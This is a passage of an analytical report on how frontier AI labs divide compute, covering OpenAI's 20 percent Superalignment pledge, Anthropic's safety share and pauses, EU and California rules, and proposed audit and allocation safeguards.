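The documented cases of overstated progress have plausible causes other than compute. The optimizer claims appeared in papers, and the desire to publish could explain them. Futurism reports that LeCun blamed Llama 4's failure on pressure from Zuckerberg to move faster. The incentives Tom McGrath described to Bloomberg combine compute and promotion, and a researcher who gets both from the same project may not know which mattered more.

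The possible motives do predict different patterns:

| Motive | Where inflation should be greatest |
|---|---|
| Compute | In requests, especially when chips are scarce and the project is close to the cut-off |
| Publication | In papers, more than in internal reports |
| Promotion | Before promotion decisions, even in teams with plenty of chips |
| Launch deadlines | Just before a release |
| Investors | In public figures, before the company raises money |
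| Honest optimism | Everywhere, including private forecasts that nobody rewards |

A shortage of compute could also inflate results when nobody is trying to impress an allocator. Wen and colleagues tuned eight settings for AdamW. Trying four alternatives for each setting, twice, would take 64 runs. If each run used 64 chips for three days, at $2 per chip-hour, a fair baseline would cost almost $600,000. A team with a small quota will be tempted to copy the old settings and use its chips on the new idea. Giving that team more chips for baselines would make its results more accurate, but wouldn't stop a team that exaggerates on purpose.

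### A study that could separate the motives

The obvious study would compare the forecasts in compute requests with what the projects later achieved. The records for it probably exist, because OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to the press report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*.

Simply comparing forecasts with results would mislead, however, because a lab funds the projects with the best forecasts, and those forecasts are the most likely to be too high by accident. Suppose projects improve a model by 5 percent on average, their true gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and honest forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation. If the lab funds the tenth of projects with the highest forecasts, their forecasts will average about 12.4 percent and their results about 8.7 percent.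 This gap of almost four points would appear even if every team had been honest. To avoid it, the lab would have to test a random sample of all the projects, including some it had refused to fund.

To test whether competition for compute leads researchers to overstate their results, a lab would need to remove that competition while leaving their other motives in place. It could randomly assign half its teams a fixed amount of compute for the quarter and let the rest compete for theirs. All the teams would still send forecasts to the same managers, and a separate team would test the projects against a well-tuned baseline. If the competing teams overestimated their results by more, competition would be the likely cause. Some of the difference might still come from ambition, since running a large project can lead to promotion.

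Each team could also give a confidential forecast to someone with no say over chips or careers. One that turned out too high would suggest honest optimism, and an even higher forecast in the team's official request would suggest exaggeration. People might make the two forecasts match to avoid looking dishonest, so this would work best if they gave the confidential one well before writing the request.

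If the gaps between forecast and result had a standard deviation of 5 points, a lab would need about 100 projects in each group to reliably detect an average exaggeration of 2 points. OpenAI had about 300 projects on its list in 2025. Testing 200 of them on 64 chips for three days each would cost about $1.8 million. Tests ten times as large would cost about $18 million, still a small part of a research budget in the billions. Funding the tests would probably be easier than finding managers willing to keep half the teams' chip allocations fixed for a quarter.

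## The 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research

Keeping a team's compute fixed is difficult even for a lab that has publicly promised to do it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team leading this research. About six people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to that amount. No other dispute over compute inside a lab is publicly documented in as much detail.

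### The promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to align a superintelligence. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast amount of compute.

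OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it pledged the same share "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one might have stopped the company from continuing to develop frontier models. "Secured to date" meant all the capacity OpenAI had, plus everything it had ordered. When Filan asked whether the proportion would stay the same as OpenAI got more chips, Leike did not promise that it would. He said the team might need much less, or might have to ask for more.

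The team needed some assurance about compute because its strategy was to use compute to make progress on alignment. It hoped, for example, to use AI models to find errors in other models' work and to automate the process of explaining a model's internals. Both methods might work better with more chips. Leike posted at the time that 20 percent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

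### Refused requests and resignations

According to Kahn's sources, the team never got a ring-fenced share (compute that managers may not reassign to another purpose), although the pledge sounded like a promise of one. They said the team received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

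Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and brought him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work. The sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute. This fits Duchin and Sosyura's finding about ties to the chief executive. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, so the failed attempt to remove Altman can't be the whole explanation.

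Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. On May 17, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

The evidence that the team was short of compute is strong. Leike said so under his own name, several people supported his account, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The claim that the team never came close to 20 percent rests only on the anonymous sources. They had good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back equity from former employees who criticised it. But they knew their own team's work best and may not have known how badly other teams needed the same chips.

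None of them gave Kahn a figure for the compute the team received. The "1% or 2%" in his article is one source's example of how OpenAI might have scheduled the pledge.

### How much compute was 20 percent?

That source said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent every year for four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

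An example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI's chips could supply 100 units of compute a year at the time of the pledge, and that this capacity triples every year. Over four years, the company has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. Suppose also that the orders it had already placed add 200 units a year from the second year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of the four-year supply |
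|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later growth | 20 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the chips in hand or on order in July 2023 | 20 | 200 | 5% |
| A fifth of the chips in hand in July 2023 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 | 0.5% |

The growth rate is illustrative but close to the actual growth in OpenAI's compute spending. If capacity doubled each year instead, the four-year supply would be 1,500 units, and the 2 percent and 0.5 percent in the table would rise to about 5 percent and 1.3 percent.

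The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, although a casual reader would probably choose it. Leike's explanation that orders counted supports the second. But OpenAI's announcement did not include that explanation, and the phrase "over the next four years" is also consistent with the last two.

On the last reading, a team that received 1 or 2 units in its first year was on schedule, and OpenAI can't break its promise before July 2027. By the fourth year, 20 units would be less than three days' worth of the company's capacity, so OpenAI could keep the promise with very little of its compute.

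Two weeks after the announcement, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put to Leike a listener's objection that a fifth of the compute secured so far might look small once OpenAI had much more. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase on that. His answer was reasonable on the size of the pledge, but it didn't say when the team would get the compute. The team had about 20 people and the chief scientist as co-leader, so it may not have seen much need to set a schedule.

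### One team or the whole company?

On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI would keep what they described as a promise to give "research on AI safety" a fifth of its computing resources and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating to safety research.

This wording made it easier for OpenAI to say yes. The senators had replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much broader subject, and they asked for a percentage only if the answer was no. They had also dropped "secured to date", an omission that would have made the promise much larger.

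Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI added that it had always intended the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. The next day, Altman also described a commitment of at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

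OpenAI has a good case that the compute was not only for the Superalignment team. Its original announcement said it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He suggested that his team might develop a method and that another team, better at large runs, might then use much of the compute. Leike's remarks are the best evidence for this view because he made them before any dispute, and he was the person who later complained.

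The company's case is much weaker on the kind of work the pledge covered. In the announcement, OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. It listed misuse, disinformation and bias among the other risks it was already addressing. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would presumably include all of this existing work.

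The difference between the original pledge and Altman's description of it could be large. Leike told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's current models had moved to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. Much of that work also made ChatGPT a better product. If OpenAI counts it as safety, the company may have been using a good part of the 20 percent before it made the pledge. The safety and security tests that OpenAI ran on Astra in the summer of 2026 would also count towards the pledge as Altman described it, but probably not towards the original.

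OpenAI could still have kept the original promise if other teams had used enough compute on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI does not seem to have published figures that would show whether they did.

### Why the team may have received so little

OpenAI's leaders may have made the pledge sincerely and then found that they needed the chips elsewhere, because demand for ChatGPT was growing quickly. But ChatGPT had been out for more than seven months when they made the pledge, so they already knew it was popular. They had also limited the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had or had ordered, which should have made it easier to keep. And reserving a share of compute is useful mainly when other teams want the chips, so strong demand helps explain the refusals but is a weak justification for them.

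The team may also have been unable to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. If the company had 50,000 chips (an invented number), a fifth would be 10,000, or 400 for each of the team's 25 members. To use them all, each member would have had to keep about six 64-chip experiments running day and night. A few very large runs could have used the chips more easily, but Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale. He also told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely.

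This is a plausible reason for starting far below 20 percent, but it doesn't explain why leaders refused the team's requests for compute. The team may have been unable to use its full share and still have been short of chips. Suppose it received 1 unit out of 100, asked for 3 more and got none. Granting every request would have quadrupled its compute but left it at 4 percent, still far below 20. Nobody has published the size of the requests, so outsiders can't tell how much research the refusals prevented.

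OpenAI's leaders may also have come to prefer a different kind of safety research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted their statement as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. A company is entitled to change its mind about which research is most promising, but Altman and Brockman published this view only after the team's leaders had left. They could have told the public earlier that the pledge no longer fitted their plans.

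The company moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it, but their compute is harder to count, because an experiment that makes a model more reliable can serve both safety and the product. After May 2024, OpenAI no longer had a single team whose compute could be compared with the 20 percent.

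### What would have made the pledge enforceable

OpenAI did not say what total the 20 percent would be measured against in any given year, when it would provide the compute, or who would check that it had. So the team had no agreed amount to point to when leaders refused its requests. A year later, the senators could ask whether OpenAI was keeping its promise but could not verify the answer.

OpenAI could easily have written a more precise pledge. It could have promised a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter for a published list of projects, and let an outside auditor compare the promise with the scheduler's logs. Readers of the auditor's report would then have known by the autumn of 2023 whether the company was behind. OpenAI could have kept the number of chips secret by publishing only the percentage of the promised chip-hours it had delivered, as Ai2 did for its internal budgets.

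OpenAI would also have needed a rule for chips the Superalignment team could not use yet, and could have lent them out as Runway does. It would then have wasted little computing power if the team was slow to develop its methods, and leaders would have had no reason to refuse the team chips from its own reserve.

This case is not enough to conclude that other labs also give their safety teams too little compute. The dispute became public because OpenAI had announced a number and two well-known researchers resigned. A lab that never announced a number could be giving its safety researchers much more compute than OpenAI did, or much less, and outsiders would have no pledge to compare it with.

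## What company rules, laws and proposals require

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate, public since September, doesn't commit the company to any share. No frontier lab seems to have a rule in force that guarantees safety research a particular share, and neither the EU nor California sets one. Existing rules affect allocation indirectly, mostly by requiring labs to wait or to document what they do.

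### What the 6 percent covers

If Anthropic spent two thirds of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on R&D, 6 percent of that R&D spending would be about $360 million. But the 6 percent estimate covers only one week, and safety's share can rise without any safety team getting more chips. Suppose safety uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and a flagship training run uses 50. When the run ends, safety's share of the compute in use doubles to 12 percent until other teams start using the freed chips.

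According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute is a poor measure of total effort. That is fair, since a researcher can spend a month designing a test that runs in an afternoon. The share is also hard to interpret without knowing how much compute the safety teams requested.

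Research led by AI agents used about 12 percent of the same total, twice as much as safety, though the two categories may overlap. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the agents' share, apparently only as examples of what a lab could do.

OpenAI has not replaced its 20 percent pledge with a newer number, and Google DeepMind and Meta do not seem to have published a share or a target. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI publishes other measurements of its research and thinks this should eventually be mandatory. OpenAI's second set of measurements, from November 2026, covers agent use, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run.

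A law of this kind would have to specify what to measure. Each company now chooses what to report. Anthropic reports the share of its computing power that goes to safety, and OpenAI reports how much goes to experiments, so nobody can compare the two labs on either measure.

### A two-week wait and a delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic placed two restrictions on itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to make for every frontier lab. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

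As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). The delay restricts which model a team's agents can run, not how many chips the team gets. Safety researchers can presumably use the new model at once, so for two weeks they would have better agents than their colleagues in capabilities research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much such waits would delay the full automation of AI research if labs kept them up while AI was speeding up that research. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians from a very uncertain model, and the second assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company that decides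 for itself what counts as a new frontier model could avoid much of the delay by giving its staff many small updates.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, in CyberScoop).

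A delay like this frees a large block of chips, and the passage doesn't specify who gets them. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway, and outsiders can't rule that out. Lifland noted that other R&D continues, and estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low.

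Another commenter, who had read the whole essay, said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could affect allocation more than the delay does, because a larger safety organisation will ask for more chips. If Anthropic published safety's share of computing power for December, as it did for July, readers could see whether it got them.

### Europe's "computational resources"

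The EU comes closest to a rule about compute. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Under Measure 8.2, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing these risks. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and "computational resources".

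OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, so their safety teams can point to a written commitment that mentions compute. Meta refused to sign, although the AI Act still applies to it.

But the resources only have to be "appropriate" to the risks, and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. An executive could defend 1 percent or 20 percent of the company's computing power. The measure also concerns people who manage the risks of the company's models, so a team preparing for future systems, as Superalignment was, might not qualify.

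Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, which is enough to influence its budget decisions. However, the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself, and a safety team's shortage of chips would probably be only one piece of evidence.

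### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for ensuring that it does so, and must cover risks from models it uses only internally. The law has no provision on how a company should divide its compute.

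It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A researcher who thinks a safety team has too few chips would usually struggle to meet the standard for protection, because a slow research project is rarely a specific danger.

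The researcher would have a much better case if the company had promised the chips in its published framework, since breaking the promise could then violate the law. Safety-minded companies can therefore use the framework to make a pledge enforceable, though the same legal risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 10,000 chips for about two days. Moving chips to a flagship model could easily be worth more than the fine, so bad publicity may be the larger deterrent.

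Employees who disclose a lab's division of compute outside the protected channels take a risk, because that information is normally confidential. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). Curi did not report what the information was.

### Bills in Congress

Three major federal proposals were pending at the start of December 2026, and none of them appears to regulate how a lab divides compute among its teams. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

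The SAFE AI Act could affect allocation most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A lab that reached such a limit would have less use for chips in capabilities research, though it could use them to serve customers instead of giving them to safety teams. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

Amodei's outline for a law has a similar gap. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and he wants the government to be able to block either step. A lab would need some compute for the assessments, but it could meet these requirements and still refuse every request for compute from its long-term safety researchers.

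Curi reports that OpenAI recently backed two state bills, one on transparency in Illinois and, at the last moment, one on independent auditing in California. Researchers told her that staff pressure had helped change the company's position on regulation. OpenAI said it bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology.

### What outsiders get to see

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The 2025 editions covered how much technical safety research a company published and how it supported outside researchers. Safety's share of compute does not seem to have been an indicator. A lab could therefore score well if its safety team had little compute but wrote good papers, and get no credit for compute-heavy safety work that it kept secret.

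In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence.

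An auditor of compute quotas would face the same difficulty as these two reviews, which covered other subjects. Readers would learn the auditor's opinion but have to take most of the evidence on trust. This would still be better than relying on the company's account alone, since in October the withheld examples made the picture worse.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and that they would monitor metrics such as the division of compute. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could check the 6 percent figure and might also find out what safety teams had asked for.

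### A third of the budget

The best-known proposal for a fixed share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use.

A third of the R&D budget is different from a third of the compute, and a lab that spends mostly on compute can't meet the budget target just by hiring safety researchers. For example, a lab might spend $70 of every $100 of its R&D budget on compute and $30 on staff. If safety got 6 percent of the compute, or $4.20, it would also need $29.10 of the $30 for staff to reach a third of the budget, so nearly every researcher would have to work on safety. If a fifth of the staff worked on safety, it would need 39 percent of the compute.

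Nobody knows whether a third is the right amount. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studied a related question with an economic model of a lab that divides compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares he tested, choosing one before knowing how well safety research works did little harm, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. That exception could matter a lot, because work that makes a model follow instructions better often helps both safety and capabilities.

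The additional safety compute in Gan's model can come from compute that serves customers, the reverse of OpenAI's transfer in 2025. Moving it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts smaller. These numbers depend heavily on how effective he assumes safety research to be. The finding that early safety compute lowers the risk is still a useful warning about pledges like OpenAI's, which could be read as leaving most of the compute until the fourth year.

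### Capping capabilities research instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research instead of guaranteeing safety research a share of computing power. Each company would log all its workloads, classify them, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The table shows the paper's example of a lab before and after such a limit.

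| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, about 70 percent of the compute that leaves capabilities work goes to customers. Other R&D, which includes safety research, gets only 7 of the 46 points. A limit on compute for capabilities work would therefore help a safety team directly only if executives gave it some of the freed chips. The limit's main purpose is to slow progress. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

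A company that must guarantee safety a share of its computing power has a reason to report product work as safety. A cap on capabilities research already exempts serving customers, so the company instead has a reason to report capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities. Counting everything a lab does would be the simplest definition, but the lab would then have no reason to move chips to safety.

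Dean and Larsen think a robust audit could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audit could easily show whether capabilities research had fallen from 66 percent to 20, but it could not reliably show whether a company had kept a promise to raise safety's share from 4 percent to 8. Checking small guaranteed shares would therefore require a more precise audit than checking large caps.

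### Six ways to constrain an allocator

A lab could adopt most of the following rules without waiting for a law.

| Design | Abuse it prevents | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced share | Taking a team's chips whenever something else seems urgent | Weak projects may keep chips | Relabel product work as safety, or deliver the chips late |
| Published criteria | Favouritism and changing standards | Unusual ideas may not fit | Write requests to match the criteria |
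| Logged reasons | Refusals that nobody can explain later | Managers' time | Use stock phrases |
| Appeal | One manager's error or grudge | Delay and more lobbying | Appeal every refusal |
| Board reporting | Executives quietly dropping a commitment | Directors' time | Report a flattering average |
| Outside audit | False figures | Risk of leaks | Hide records or run work on outside chips |

The most serious weakness of a reserved share is that a lab can meet it by relabelling existing work. Suppose a lab gives safety 6 of its 100 units of computing power and promises to raise this to 20. It could keep the promise by counting as safety 14 units it already uses to make its chatbot more reliable. Altman described OpenAI's pledge as covering safety efforts across the whole company, which would have allowed this kind of relabelling.

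A random sample can catch crude relabelling. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction f of that compute has the wrong label, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

With 14 of 20 units mislabelled, a mislabelled project would almost certainly appear. The chance is 96 percent if f is 10 percent and 45 percent if f is 2 percent. These figures assume that a reader can spot a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes.

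Published criteria would help researchers whose managers don't know them personally, but they would also show every team what to claim. If a criterion were "likely to improve the next flagship model", teams would have a reason to make optimistic forecasts unless the lab also published how past ones turned out. For commitments to the public, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* offers a useful format. The company dates each goal, keeps the original wording and archives the goal after completing or significantly changing it. One archived goal, on testing safeguards, had a deadline of January 1, 2027, and Anthropic recorded completing it on October 6, 2026. A compute commitment in this format would be hard to reinterpret quietly, although Anthropic still judges whether it has met its own goals.

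Logging the reasons for decisions takes little time. If a manager spends five minutes recording the size of a request, the decision and the reason, 300 requests take 25 hours. If OpenAI had kept such a log and let an auditor read it, the public might know how many chips the Superalignment team requested and why leaders refused. Even if managers wrote "not a strategic priority" every time, an auditor could see whether one team received the phrase far more often than others. A lab's lawyers may dislike the log because a court could ask to see it and find such a pattern.

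An appeal would be most useful to people with little bargaining power. Curi describes elite researchers whose skills are so scarce that they can challenge executives and influence company policy. These researchers can already appeal informally by threatening to leave, but junior researchers lack that leverage. If appeals are unrestricted, though, every refused team will file one, much as Ai2's researchers all marked their jobs HIGH. A lab could limit each team to one appeal per quarter and not count appeals that succeed. The person who hears the appeal should not be running a project that needs the same chips.

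Europe's Code already includes a loose form of board reporting, since management bodies are supposed to oversee safety resources. An annual average could hide from directors six months in which a team had almost no computing power. They would learn more from a quarterly list comparing what each safety team requested, what leaders promised and what the scheduler delivered. The list should also show the worst-served team's figures separately, as Ai2 did for its time budgets.

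Outside audits could make the other five rules more credible. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is true of the number of chip-hours a job used, but an auditor also has to judge what the job was for. The company could also pay another firm to run some of its experiments, which would keep them out of its own logs. Dean and Larsen list both outside compute and wrongly labeled jobs among the loopholes that worry them most, and recommend that companies explicitly state that they are not using these loopholes.

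### Why allocators want discretion

All six rules take some freedom away from people who may need it in an emergency. When OpenAI needed chips for urgent safety and security tests on Astra in the summer of 2026, it would have responded more slowly if every team had owned a fixed share or could have delayed the transfer with an appeal. A minimum share for safety alone would not have slowed the response, because the company would have been free to exceed it.

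Labs also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, though it applies mostly to individual projects. Competitors could learn what a lab thinks will work from a detailed account of which projects receive chips, and a sudden change could reveal a breakthrough. Anthropic published safety's share of its R&D compute without naming individual projects, and a competitor probably couldn't use that figure to build a better model.

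Allocators also need to be able to stop failing projects. If a team can keep its chips by citing a rule, the lab loses some of the benefit of having a central allocator. This is a strong argument against guaranteeing every project a quota, but a weaker one against reserving compute for a whole field such as safety, since leaders can still close a bad safety project and give its chips to a better one.

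Requiring permission before each transfer would slow a lab down. A sensible compromise is to let executives move chips immediately but require them to record the reason within a few days. If the lab had promised that compute to safety work, it could also require them to return the same number of chip-hours by a fixed date or tell the board why they can't. Executives could still make a bad decision under this rule, but they could not extend a temporary transfer indefinitely without explaining it to someone outside their management chain.
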